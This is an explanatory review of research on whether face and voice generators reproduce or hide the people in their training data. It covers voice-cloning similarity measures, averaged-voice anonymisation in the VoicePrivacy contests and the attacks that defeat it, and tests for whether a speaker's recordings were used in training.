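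Geissbühler, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Synthetic Face Datasets Generation via Latent Space Exploration from Brownian Identity Diffusion*, instead moved faces away from the training data while generating them. Their method treats each face's embedding as a soft ball that pushes back when another comes too close. With *d* for the angle between the embeddings of a synthetic face and a real one, and *d₀* for the smallest angle allowed without a penalty, the penalty is

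*½(d₀ − d)² if d is less than d₀, and 0 otherwise*

If *d₀* is 1.3 radians, or about 74 degrees, a synthetic face at 1.2 radians from a training face has a penalty of 0.005, and one at 0.8 radians has a penalty of 0.125. The program repeatedly adjusts the numbers it feeds to the generator to reduce the total penalty. Similar penalties keep the invented people distinct from one another and stop the program from choosing numbers that produce unrealistic faces.

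To check whether pushing synthetic faces away from the training faces made the pictures less useful, the team trained face recognisers on them. Without any push, the recognisers averaged 77.44% accuracy on five standard tests. With *d₀* at 1.3 radians, the average was 78.38%, and it fell to 75.22% only at the strongest setting, 1.5 radians. The gain at 1.3 is small enough that it could be chance, but the method did not visibly reduce accuracy over a wide range of settings. At 1.5 radians, synthetic faces had to be almost at right angles to every training face, about as far apart as two unrelated people typically are, which probably left the program too little room.

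This comparison measured how useful the faces were, not whether people could still recognise anyone in them. The method also relies on one recogniser's embeddings, and the disagreement over HyperFace shows that a face can be far from a real person in one recogniser's embeddings but close in another's.

### Copies of whole pictures

Image generators can also reproduce training pictures almost exactly. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), a paper on testing whether a model was trained on a given image, uses 74 pictures apparently memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10 by Midjourney 6. The 74 include only copies that researchers looked for and found, so their tiny share of the billions of pictures in the dataset does not measure how often the model memorizes pictures.

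As with text, a model is more likely to memorize a picture that is duplicated in its training data. To imitate a person, however, it can draw on hundreds of different pictures of them. A model may therefore easily imitate an actor who has 1,000 different portraits online, even if it cannot reproduce any of those portraits. It may also reproduce a much-copied stock photograph almost unchanged without being able to draw the person in it by name.

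## How voice models keep speakers apart

Many speech models train on recordings of hundreds or thousands of people, but they seldom speak in a blend of those voices unless someone deliberately averages them. This is because developers usually give the model a signal that identifies the speaker of each training recording, and the model makes smaller errors when it uses that signal.

Suppose half of a model's examples of a vowel come from someone who speaks at a pitch of 120 hertz, and half from someone who speaks at 210 hertz. If training penalises squared error and the model's input doesn't identify the speaker, its best prediction is the average, 165 hertz, which is wrong by 45 hertz every time. Adding a speaker label to the input lets the model predict 120 hertz for one person and 210 for the other, which reduces the error to zero.

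Some models can keep voices apart without this signal. They generate sound in short slices and use each slice to predict the next, so a sentence that starts in a low voice tends to stay in that voice. This may be why the model in Multivocal's experiment, which had one label for two pitches, always spoke at one pitch or the other.

### Labels, embeddings and reference recordings

The simplest signal is a label for each training speaker. *Effect of data reduction on sequence-to-sequence neural TTS* (Latorre, Lachowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes an Amazon system of this kind, trained on recordings of four women, two men and a child. Each label was a list of seven numbers, with a 1 in that speaker's position and 0 everywhere else, so the third speaker was (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The model used the text and the label to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each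 frequency over time. Another network, trained on recordings of 74 speakers in 17 languages, turned the spectrogram into sound.

Latorre and colleagues tested whether mixing speakers in training made them harder to recognise. Listeners heard a real recording of one speaker, then a different sentence generated by each model, and rated whether the voices matched on a scale from 0 ("definitely a different person") to 100 ("definitely the same person").

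| What listeners heard | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real recordings of the speaker | 76.0 |
| A model trained on that speaker alone | 70.7 |
| A model trained on 5,000 sentences from each of the seven speakers | 73.1 |
| A model trained on 1,250 sentences from that speaker and 5,000 from each of the other six | 71.3 |

The differences between the models were small and could be due to chance. In the last row, the speaker supplied only 4% of the training sentences, compared with 14% in the equal mix, but the voice was about as recognisable. The voices showed no sign of merging, though the test used only seven speakers, far fewer than current systems use, and the single-speaker average covers only five of them.

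The other speakers' recordings made the system more reliable. The model trained on 5,000 sentences from each person spoke 93.5% of test sentences without skipping sounds, repeating itself or getting stuck, compared with 46.2% for models trained on 15,000 sentences from one person. The seven speakers pronounce words in largely the same way, so each person's recordings help the model speak in the others' voices. VentureBeat (2019) quotes Lachowicz as saying that this could give voice assistants many customisable styles without performers spending days in a recording booth.

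A label distinguishes speakers but contains no information about how they sound. Other systems give each training speaker an embedding, often of 64 to 256 numbers, and adjust it during training along with the rest of the model. *Speaker Generation* (Stanton, Shannon and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that stores these embeddings in a table with one row per speaker. Unlike the weights in most generative models, each row belongs to one person, because the program uses it only when training on that person's recordings. With 1,100 speakers and 128 numbers each, the table contains 140,800 numbers. Adding a speaker adds a row without taking space from the others.

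Labels and tables work only for people in the training data. To imitate anyone else, a system needs a reference recording of that person at the time of use. Some systems pass the recording through a speaker recogniser to obtain an embedding. Others, such as Meta's VoiceBox, use the sound itself. VoiceBox is trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings, using the words and the surrounding sound. Filling a gap in the wrong voice would produce a large error, so the model learns to match the surrounding voice. A user can then supply a few seconds of someone's speech and some new words, and the model speaks those words in the same voice.

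In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a version of VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people. They tested it by cloning the voices of people outside that collection from three-second samples. The clones had an average speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.649 to the originals.

### How to read a SIM score

Kim and colleagues used real recordings to interpret SIM scores, since a score of 0.649 does not mean that a clone is 65% accurate. They applied the same recogniser to 100 random pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 100 from different speakers, all taken from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings.

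| Real recordings | Average SIM | Middle half of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| Different speakers | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.17 |

By this measure, the clones were about as similar to their targets as two real recordings of the same person are to each other. A score of 0.4 would be hard to interpret, because it lies between the two groups and 100 pairs are too few to show how often strangers score that high.

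Listeners can rate a voice clone as more similar to a sample of someone's speech than a genuine recording of that person. When 25 people rated similarity from 1 to 5, clones of unfamiliar speakers averaged 4.47 and genuine recordings averaged 3.70. The raters were asked to consider speaking style, background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the voice. A clone can copy all of these from the sample, but a person may sound different in another recording.

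Similarity scores depend on how much speech goes into each embedding, as well as on the recogniser. Stanton and colleagues used a different recogniser and averaged its embeddings over many sentences. The same synthetic voice reading two sets of texts then had a similarity of about 0.85, well above the 0.66 for pairs of single recordings in LibriSpeech. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) reports that objective measures saturate among the strongest systems, so SIM may not separate them even within one test.

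SIM is less reliable as a measure of how alike two different people sound. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings from 43 speech and audio models with listeners' similarity ratings for 152 Japanese and English speakers. The embeddings matched the ratings only partly, and how closely varied widely between models. WavLM, which many speech recognisers build on, matched relatively well, while the speech generator Qwen3-TTS did worse.

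A recogniser that makes fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily agree better with listeners about how similar two voices sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained recognisers in 35 ways and measured each one's *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. They also compared each recogniser's ranking of 16,905 pairs of different speakers with listeners' ratings, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 and had almost no relation to the error rate.

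How well recognisers agreed with listeners depended on the training objective. Those trained to sort recordings into thousands of named speakers agreed least. They spread speakers across many independent directions in the embedding, while people seem to judge voices by only a few qualities. When Chen and colleagues restricted one recogniser's embeddings to three numbers, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74. But recognisers with such short embeddings had error rates of 13% or more, compared with less than 2% before the restriction.

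SIM can be good evidence that a clone matches its target but poor evidence of whether people will hear a resemblance. A synthetic voice could have a low SIM to an actor's recordings and still remind colleagues of the actor.

### Why more speakers can improve cloning

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, found that voice cloning improved as the number of speakers in the training data grew. If adding speakers blurred individual voices, cloning should have got worse. They used an existing speech generator, XTTS-v2, to produce training sets in up to 1,000 voices, then trained a much smaller model on each set. The number of sentences stayed at about 28,500, so each speaker contributed about 570 sentences when there were 50 speakers and about 57 when there were 500.

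The small model's SIM kept rising until there were about 500 speakers, while its pronunciation and overall sound quality stopped improving at about 50. This is probably because a model trained on a few voices can use each embedding as little more than a label, whereas one trained on hundreds has to learn how differences between embeddings correspond to differences in sound. It can then apply what it learned to new embeddings.

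The test measured cloning of people outside the training data, so it doesn't show that the contributors became easier to imitate. The training voices were also synthetic, and the small model remained well behind XTTS-v2 in similarity even with 1,000 speakers. Still, the experiment separates the number of speakers from the amount of speech, and it doesn't support the idea that adding speakers protects people from voice cloning. Training on a variety of speakers helps anyone with a short recording of another person to clone that person's voice.

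### Voices sampled without a reference

A system with a table of speaker embeddings can also produce voices that belong to nobody in the table. TacoSpawn, the system in *Speaker Generation*, fits a combination of bell curves to the training speakers' embeddings, then draws a new embedding at random from those curves and speaks in that voice. The new embedding statistically resembles those of real speakers, but nothing prevents it from being close to one of them.

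To check for this, Stanton and colleagues had the system read sentences in both its training voices and its new ones. They averaged a recogniser's embeddings for each voice and defined the distance between two voices as 1 minus their cosine similarity. They then compared two quantities:

*usual gap = median distance from a training voice to the nearest other training voice*

*new-voice gap = median distance from a generated voice to the nearest training voice*

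If the new-voice gap is much smaller than the usual gap, the system may be copying its training speakers, and if it is much larger, the new voices may not sound like real people. For example, when the team sampled from a recogniser's embeddings instead of the learned table, the new-voice gap was 0.35 and the usual gap was 0.20. A third measure, the median distance from each new voice to the nearest other new voice, shows whether the new voices differ from one another.

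The table includes two later systems. PromptSpeaker (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) creates a voice from a written description. VoiceLens (Shi and Li, 2023) lets users control traits such as age and gender.

| System and training speakers | Usual gap | New-voice gap | Between generated voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TacoSpawn, 1,230 speakers | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| TacoSpawn, 1,100 speakers | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
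| TacoSpawn, 1,468 speakers | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| PromptSpeaker, 792 speakers | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| VoiceLens, 1,489 speakers | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, because the recordings and recognisers differ between rows. PromptSpeaker's figures are means, not medians, and its last column compares voices made from the same description.

TacoSpawn's new voices were typically as far from the nearest training voice as each training voice was from its own nearest neighbour. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a person's nearest neighbour among a thousand speakers may sound very similar to them. In early experiments with 1,100 speakers, both distances were 0.20, only slightly more than the 0.15 between samples of the same voice reading different texts.

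PromptSpeaker's new voices were closer to training speakers (a distance of 0.085) than those speakers usually were to one another (0.113). Zhang and colleagues still consider the voices new, because 0.085 is nearer to 0.113 than to 0.024, the distance between two samples of the same voice. By Stanton and colleagues' standard, this result is a warning sign. The test used only 20 descriptions, too few to show how often the system comes close to a contributor's voice.

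Sampled voices can also resemble each other more than they resemble real people. *Synth2Aug* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sampled voices from a system trained on 2,218 speakers to create training data for a speaker recogniser. The average similarity was almost 0.5 between two sampled voices, but only about 0.185 between a sampled voice and a real training voice. To get distinct voices, the team rejected any candidate whose similarity to one already chosen exceeded 0.4. Some of the resemblance may come from the synthesiser, since recognisers can also respond to artefacts in synthetic speech.

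VoiceLens shows a milder form of the same tendency, with a gap of 0.22 between generated voices and 0.26 between training voices. Shi and Li estimated that, among 5,000 samples, 2,858 voices were all at least 0.26 apart. There were only 1,489 training speakers, so these voices could not each be a copy of a different speaker. This implies that many of the voices were new, but does not show which ones.

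### The closest match

A contributor has more reason to care about the generated voice most like their own than about the typical distance. A median distance can hide a few exact copies, as the average scores for synthetic faces can. If ten of 1,000 generated voices copied training speakers, the median would barely change.

The number of voices people generate also matters. A small chance of a close match per voice adds up on a service with many users, as it does with repeated queries to a language model.

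*VoxGenesis* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) examined close matches directly. For each generated voice, the team used a recogniser to find the three most similar clips in the training data, then asked 20 listeners how likely it was that the same person was speaking. On a scale from 0 to 1, a version of TacoSpawn that the team had trained averaged 0.59. Four versions of the team's own system, VoxGenesis, averaged 0.28 to 0.38, and real speech averaged 0.22. Listeners therefore often found a plausible match for TacoSpawn's voices, even though its typical distances had looked reassuring in the original study. The team was testing a competitor's method, and the scores are averages, so they don't show the worst case.

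Reporting the closest match for every voice would be more informative than reporting a median, which can hide a few near-copies. *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation* (2025) does this for 100 generated voices, plotting each one's highest similarity to any of the ten speakers used to build the system. However, ten speakers offer far fewer chances for an accidental match than the thousands used to build a commercial system.

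### Current voice-design systems

Many newer systems create a voice from a written description, such as "a husky voice from a middle-aged man", with no reference recording. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available systems of this kind. They gave each one a general request for natural, conversational speech, had it read 30,000 sentences, and compared the variety of its voices with the variety in real recordings of the same sentences.

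Their main measure, the *Vendi score*, estimates how many completely different voices would produce the same variety. It starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of recordings, divided by the number of recordings. From this table a standard calculation extracts a set of numbers, *λ₁, λ₂* and so on, which add up to 1 and show how the variety is distributed. The score is

*exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …))*

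If all the recordings are identical, one *λ* is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If half are in one voice and half in a completely dissimilar one, two *λ* values are ½ and the score is 2. Real speakers' voices are partly similar, so the score is not a count of people.

The team first checked whether 11 recognisers could measure variety, using sets of real recordings with 6 to 240 speakers. Three failed because their scores stayed below 4 even with 240 speakers. A study that relied on those three could have missed a large difference between systems.

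With the other eight recognisers, every system produced a narrower range of voices than real speech contains. MOSS-VoiceGenerator came closest, and VoxCPM2 had by far the narrowest range. Three of the systems had settings that control randomness, but no setting made the range as wide as in real speech. Five of the seven systems produced less varied voices when asked for a woman than for a man. The largest difference was in Qwen3-TTS, which scored 16.6 for women and 28.1 for men.

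More detailed descriptions don't guarantee different voices either. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) generated 120 candidate voices from descriptions that combined pitch, speed, timbre, accent and style. Only 50 remained after it filtered them for diversity with a speaker recogniser.

A narrow range of voices could increase or reduce the risk of resemblance. If a system keeps returning to a voice unlike any contributor's, most contributors are safer than they would be with more varied output. But if that voice resembles one contributor, the system will keep producing the resemblance for users who never asked for that person. Lin, Dong and colleagues measured how much the voices varied, not how closely they resembled the training speakers. Measuring resemblance would require the developers' training recordings or other recordings of the same people.

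## Averaging voices to hide a speaker

Voice models seldom blend their training speakers by accident, but engineers sometimes average voices deliberately to disguise a speaker. A call centre may want another company to analyse its calls, or a broadcaster may want to air an interview, without revealing who is speaking. *Voice anonymisation* software keeps the words and replaces the voice, and one well-known method makes the new voice by averaging other people's. Since 2020, researchers have tested such software in a series of contests called the VoicePrivacy Challenge.

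### The averaging method

The organisers provide a baseline system for entrants to improve on. It works in four steps:

1. The software splits a recording into the speech sounds, the pitch over time, and an embedding of the voice with 512 numbers.
2. It compares this embedding with those of a pool of other speakers, all audiobook readers, and finds the 200 least similar.
3. It picks 100 of the 200 at random and averages their embeddings.
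4. A *vocoder*, a program that generates sound, speaks the original speech sounds at the original pitch in the averaged voice.

In *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization*, Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020) chose these numbers for a pool of 1,160 speakers. They averaged as many as 100 voices because transcription software made far more mistakes when they averaged fewer.

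The method is meant to produce a voice that belongs to nobody. The contests measured how well attackers could identify the person speaking, but not whether anyone could identify the 100 people whose voices were averaged.

### What the attacker knows

In the contests, an attacker has an anonymised recording and some recordings of a suspect, and uses a speaker recogniser to decide whether the suspect is the speaker in both. The organisers measure protection by the attacker's equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally likely. A higher EER means better protection, and at 50% the attacker is only guessing.

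The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, distinguish three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Recordings of the suspect | Recogniser trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Ordinary speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised with the same software | Ordinary speech |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised with the same software | Anonymised speech |

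The informed attackers only need a copy of the software, which they can run on the suspect's recordings. They do not know which random voices it picked for the person they want to identify. The semi-informed attacker also runs the software on recordings of hundreds of other people, then trains a recogniser to find whatever still distinguishes them.

The averaging baseline did worse as the attackers improved:

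| Contest | Attacker | EER without protection | EER with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ignorant | 3.3% | Above 50% |
| 2020 | Lazy-informed | 3.3% | Below 37.8% |
| 2022, same baseline | Semi-informed | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| 2022, new vocoder | Semi-informed | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| 2024 | Semi-informed | 4.6% | 6.1% |

The 2022 figures are from *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2022), and the 2024 figures are from *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The test recordings and the attacker's recogniser changed in 2024, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. An EER can exceed 50% against an ignorant attacker, probably because the software chooses voices unlike the speaker's, which can make two recordings of the same speaker sound less alike than recordings of two different people.

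In a 2024 test, averaging barely protected speakers. The attacker's equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.4% to 4.7% for men but fell from 8.8% to 7.5% for women, so the attacker did slightly better on women's disguised voices than on their original ones. The test compared recordings with those of only 29 known speakers, too few to show that averaging harms women's privacy, but there was no sign that it helped them.

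Informed attackers can also defeat methods other than averaging. In 2020, another system had an EER above 50% against ignorant attackers but only 3.75% against lazy-informed ones. It took its replacement voices from the small group of test speakers instead of a large separate pool.

People without such software are much easier to fool. In the 2020 contest, 47 native English speakers compared original and anonymised recordings, and the disguised voices sounded much less like the original speakers. The baseline may therefore stop a colleague from recognising someone on the radio, but it doesn't stop an attacker with the right software.

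### Why the average gives the speaker away

The averaged voice contains none of the speaker's voice, but the speaker's embedding determines which 200 voices are farthest away. Two recordings of the same person have similar embeddings, so they produce similar lists of 200. Even if the random choices differ, two sets of 100 taken from the same 200 share 50 voices on average.

Averaging also removes most of the randomness that could have hidden the speaker. If the 200 voices have a standard deviation of *σ* on one entry of the embedding, the average of a random 100 varies around the average of all 200 by only

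*σ × √((1/100) × (100/199)) ≈ 0.07σ*

The averaged voice varies less than a single voice picked at random from the list, which would vary by the full *σ*. An attacker can therefore predict the averaged voice quite accurately from a recording of the suspect.

In *Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization*, Panariello, Todisco and Evans (2023) measured how much protection came from replacing the embedding and how much from generating the new speech. They tested four groups of speakers with three vocoders. With the original embeddings, the equal error rate (EER) was between 0.2% and 1.1%. When they compared the averaged embeddings directly, before generating any sound, it rose to only 2.5% to 5.6%. When the recogniser extracted new embeddings from the vocoder's speech, the EER was 14.5% to 31%.

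The averaged embeddings were far from the originals, with a cosine similarity of about −0.3. They were still easy to tell apart because the software had moved every speaker's embedding in a predictable way. Similarly, if everyone in a city gave the point on the opposite side of the globe as their address, all the addresses would be wrong, but anyone who knew the rule could work out where each person lived.

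Most of the protection came from the vocoder's failure to reproduce the voice it was given, which Panariello and colleagues call *vocoder drift*. They trained a network to undo the drift by predicting the averaged embedding from the finished speech. An attacker can make training examples for this network by anonymising any collection of speech, without knowing who the speakers are. This attack lowered the EER to between 3.1% and 16.5%. It was the strongest attack in 5 of the 12 combinations of vocoder and speaker group, and the semi-informed attack was the strongest in most of the others.

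A simpler attack needs no training. In *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization*, Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025) anonymised recordings of 29 suspects, extracted an embedding for each suspect from the anonymised recordings, and chose the suspect whose embedding was closest to the disguised speaker's. When the attacker had the same recordings that the speaker had disguised, the attack always identified the speaker if the new voice was an average, but only 20% of the time if it was a single voice picked at random. Guessing would be right 3.4% of the time. The table shows the results when the attacker had other recordings of the same people.

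| New voice | Correct identifications | With pitch and speech sounds held constant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original speech) | 96.7% | 100% |
| Average of 100 of the 200 farthest | 76.3% | 93% |
| Average of 100 of the 200 nearest | 77.6% | 93.1% |
| Average of 100 from the whole pool | 46.3% | 3.5% |
| One voice from the whole pool | 11.2% | 3.4% |

The results for the nearest and farthest voices are almost the same, so choosing voices unlike the speaker's gives no extra protection. Any selection rule that depends on the speaker's voice gives attackers information they can use. A conventional speaker classifier trained for the same task identified only 19.6% of people disguised with the 200 farthest voices, so a test that relied on it would have greatly underestimated the risk.

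The attack had advantages that the 2024 contest did not allow. It used several recordings of the disguised speaker, all in the same averaged voice, whereas the contest required software to choose the new voice separately for each recording. It also had only 29 suspects to choose from, and Bauer and colleagues did not test it on thousands or millions.

### Pitch, rhythm and words

Bauer and colleagues identified 46.3% of speakers whose recordings were disguised with an average of 100 voices from the whole pool. The average itself should reveal nothing about the speaker, since the choice of voices doesn't depend on who is speaking. The identifying information came from the original pitch and speech sounds, which the software copies into the disguised recording. When the researchers gave every recording the same pitch and speech sounds, they identified speakers no better than by guessing.

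A single random voice hid the same clues much better, probably because single voices differ enough to mask small differences in pitch and pronunciation, which stand out when every voice is a similar average of 100 random ones. In 2022, the organisers measured how much more similar a recogniser rated two recordings of one speaker than recordings of different speakers. The original averaging baseline reduced that difference by about 90%. Making everyone sound alike to an ordinary recogniser is therefore not enough to hide who is speaking.

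Using the single voice also left the words slightly easier to transcribe than averaging the nearest or farthest voices did. But that voice belongs to a real person, and Bauer and colleagues note that using it amounts to impersonating that person. Differential privacy can limit how much the choice of donor voice reveals about the speaker, but it does not protect the donor from impersonation.

Rhythm can also identify people. In the 2024 contest, a team from the French telecoms company Orange entered six versions of a system that used a random donor voice. One version, which predicted new timing and pitch from the speech sounds, had an EER of 28.5%, while another that kept the speaker's own timing and pitch had an EER of 15.2%. Adding random noise to the pitch in a related version raised the EER only from 15.4% to 17.3%. This suggests that much of the identifying information was in the timing,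 although stronger noise might have helped more. One of the newer baselines randomly changes the pitch and loudness of each speech sound but not its length. Tomashenko and colleagues' paper on the third contest cites later research showing that the lengths of speech sounds can identify people after anonymisation.

Accent probably remains too, since the averaging baseline copies much of how the speaker pronounced each sound. The contests provide little evidence of how much accent helps an attacker, because few of the test recordings contain strong accents.

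They also provide little evidence about word choice. Audiobook readers speak an author's words, while a caller might mention an employer, a street or an illness, or use a favourite phrase. Voice anonymisation is designed to preserve those words. Deleting names helps, but the rest of the conversation may still identify the speaker.

### Protection from current systems

Most of the stronger systems in the 2024 contest did not rely on averaging. Thirteen teams entered 36 systems, six of which reached an EER of at least 40% against the organisers' semi-informed attacker. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the recording and had a synthetic voice read the text. This removes the speaker's voice, pitch and rhythm, but also most of the emotion. Software that sorted recordings into four emotions was 71% accurate on the originals and 31% accurate on the processed versions, where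 guessing would give 25%.

Four entries replaced the speaker's embedding with an average of voices from a pool, in one case with random noise added, and their EERs ranged from 5.1% to 18%. Another team mixed an average with a randomly generated embedding and got an EER of 36.9% with 90% of the weight on the average, and 40.4% with 80%. The extra randomness may have helped, but the team did not follow the rules for preparing the attacker's training data, so both figures may be too high.

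Even the systems that followed the rules hid speakers less well than their scores suggested. In a follow-up contest, the organisers invited teams to attack seven of the better systems from 2024, including three baselines that don't average voices. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that the best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the system. The most successful team adapted a recogniser that others had trained on ordinary speech to the anonymised recordings. The best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%. (The 2026 paper gives lower figures for the same contest, and its figures conflict with each other.) The transcription system that scored 49.5% was not one of the seven, so it has not been tested against these stronger attackers.

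An EER of 25% is moderate protection for a typical speaker, but it is an average. Someone with an unusual voice or way of speaking could be much easier to identify. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring the risk for the people who are hardest to hide.

### The people in the average

How well a blend hides the people whose voices went into it depends on how many there are. Suppose that two recordings of the same person have a cosine similarity of *s*, and recordings of different people have a similarity of *c*. If software averages embeddings of equal length from *K* people, the similarity between that average and a new recording of one of them is

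*[s + (K − 1)c] / √(K[1 + (K − 1)c])*

For someone outside the blend, *c* replaces *s* in the top line. The table uses the averages Kim and colleagues measured for audiobook readers, 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers.

| Voices in the blend | Similarity to a person in it | Similarity to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
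| 100 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

An equal blend of two voices is much closer to both of those voices than to a stranger's. If one person supplies 70% of the blend, their similarity to it rises to 0.62, almost as high as the similarity between two real recordings of the same person. With 100 voices, the contributors are hardly more similar to the blend than anyone else is. The similarity to outsiders rises with the number of voices because the blend approaches an average voice, which is a little like everyone's.

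These figures are for embeddings, before a vocoder turns them into sound. Vocoder drift could make the finished voice very different from the intended blend, so only a test on finished speech would show how recognisable the people whose voices were blended are.

Blending a few voices can hide the speaker better than averaging 100, but it can also expose the donors more. One 2024 entry picked four speakers at random for each recording and mixed their sound features with random weights. It reached an EER of 34.5%, and transcription software made only slightly more mistakes on the disguised speech than on the original. The random choice of donors reveals nothing about the person being disguised. But each donor contributes far more than someone in an average of 100, and the contest did not measure whether anyone could recognise the donors.

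Even an average of 100 voices may not hide whose voices were included. If the average's 512 numbers were independent and a tester could see them exactly, members and non-members would be about 2.3 standard deviations apart by the *√(d/n)* formula, and the tester would answer correctly about 87% of the time. In practice the numbers are correlated and the tester has only the vocoder's output, so accuracy is probably lower. Someone in the pool who suspects that a company used their voice might still learn more from a statistical test than from listening for a resemblance.

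## Detecting whether a person's recordings or writing were used

A record-level test estimates whether a particular recording or document was in the training data. A person-level test estimates whether any of a person's recordings or writing was, and it can use material that the developer never had. The person-level test is often more practical because contributors, such as audiobook narrators, seldom know which of their works a developer collected. It can also combine evidence from many works.

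### How weak traces add up

Suppose a test gives each recording a score, and training on a person's speech raises the scores of their recordings by a fifth of a standard deviation. One score then says almost nothing, because the scores of members and non-members overlap almost completely. Averaging the scores of *m* recordings from one person widens the gap, just as extra measurements make a person easier to trace in a set of averages:

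*gap for m recordings = √m × gap for one recording*

The gap is in standard deviations.

Researchers usually report how well such a test works as an *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 9 and 4, and two non-members score 6 and 2, the member scores higher in three of the four member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a test that scores every member above every non-member gives 1.0.

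A test with a good AUC can still be too unreliable to support an accusation. Many studies therefore also report the *true positive rate at 1% false positives*, which is the share of members that score above a threshold only 1% of non-members exceed. If 8 of 200 members exceed it, the rate is 4%. The table gives both measures for the example above, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Recordings | Gap in standard deviations | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
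|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

These figures assume that the errors in the scores are independent. Averaging does not remove an error that all of a person's recordings share. For example, some voices may be easy for any model to copy, so every recording of them would score high, whether or not a developer had used it.

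### Speakers in fine-tuned voice models

In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can tell from a voice model's output alone if a speaker's recordings were used to train it. They studied *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains a general model further on a smaller collection, such as one company's recordings of its narrators.

The tester gives the model one of the target's recordings with its transcript and has it speak the same words in the same voice. A voice-cloning model can do this for anyone, but it tends to match the voice more closely if the fine-tuning data included that speaker. The tester then measures the speaker similarity between the real and generated speech. The test requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities.

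For each of two public datasets, the team took 50 speakers, fine-tuned three models (CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2) on some of them, and kept the rest as non-members. VCTK contains English speakers with various accents, reading mostly newspaper sentences. The British Dialect dataset covers six regional varieties of English from Britain and Ireland. The tester normally had three recordings of the target, generated five versions of each, and joined the recordings to get a more stable embedding.

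Detection was weakest for XTTS-v2, with an AUC of 0.841 on VCTK and 0.949 on British Dialect. CosyVoice2 reached 0.980 on VCTK, where the test identified 85% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On British Dialect, CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS had AUCs close to 1.0. Cai and colleagues suggest that speakers with more distinctive accents leave clearer traces.

The test was more accurate with more recordings. With one recording, the AUC was about 0.87 and the test identified about 47% of members at a 1% false positive rate. With three, these rose to about 0.96 and 82%. They levelled off at seven to nine recordings, with an AUC near 1.0 and about 95% of members identified. Most professional voice actors have that many public recordings.

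The traces of a speaker's identity were mainly in CosyVoice2's *acoustic decoder*, which turns sound codes into a spectrogram. A separate language model produces those codes from text. Speakers were almost as easy to detect when the team fine-tuned only the decoder as when they fine-tuned everything, but the AUC fell to 0.728 when they fine-tuned only the language model. XTTS-v2's fine-tuning leaves its decoder unchanged, which may explain its lower scores.

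The team also tested whether a single recording had been used in training, by aligning the real and generated versions in time and comparing their fine detail. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The test still worked when the recordings left out of training were by the same speakers, so it was not just recognising the voice. The language model mattered more in this test, with an AUC of 0.818 when the team fine-tuned it alone and 0.685 when they fine-tuned only the decoder. Recordings with little silence were the easiest to detect, probably because they contain more speech to compare.

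A developer might try to prevent detection by ending the fine-tuning early, before the model fits its data too closely. This lowered the AUC for single recordings from 0.896 to 0.748, but the AUC for speakers was still 0.900. Adding clearly audible noise to the tester's recordings left the speaker AUC at 0.923. Cutting the recordings to a fifth of their length lowered it to 0.695, but a service that did this would also have less speech from which to clone its customers' voices. Only differential privacy made the test little better than random guessing.

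### From 50 speakers to thousands

These results do not show that a tester could detect one speaker among the thousands in a large model's original training data. The experiment fine-tuned models on at most 50 speakers, so each speaker supplied at least 2% of the recordings on average. In a collection of 7,000 speakers, such as the one Kim and colleagues used to train their version of VoiceBox, the average share is about 0.014%. Membership attacks on face generators became much weaker as each person's share of the photographs fell.

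Cai and colleagues did not vary the number of speakers, and no published test on speech generators seems to have done so. To separate the effect of the number of contributors from that of each person's share, a test would need to add speakers while keeping the amount of speech per person fixed, then divide a fixed total among more speakers.

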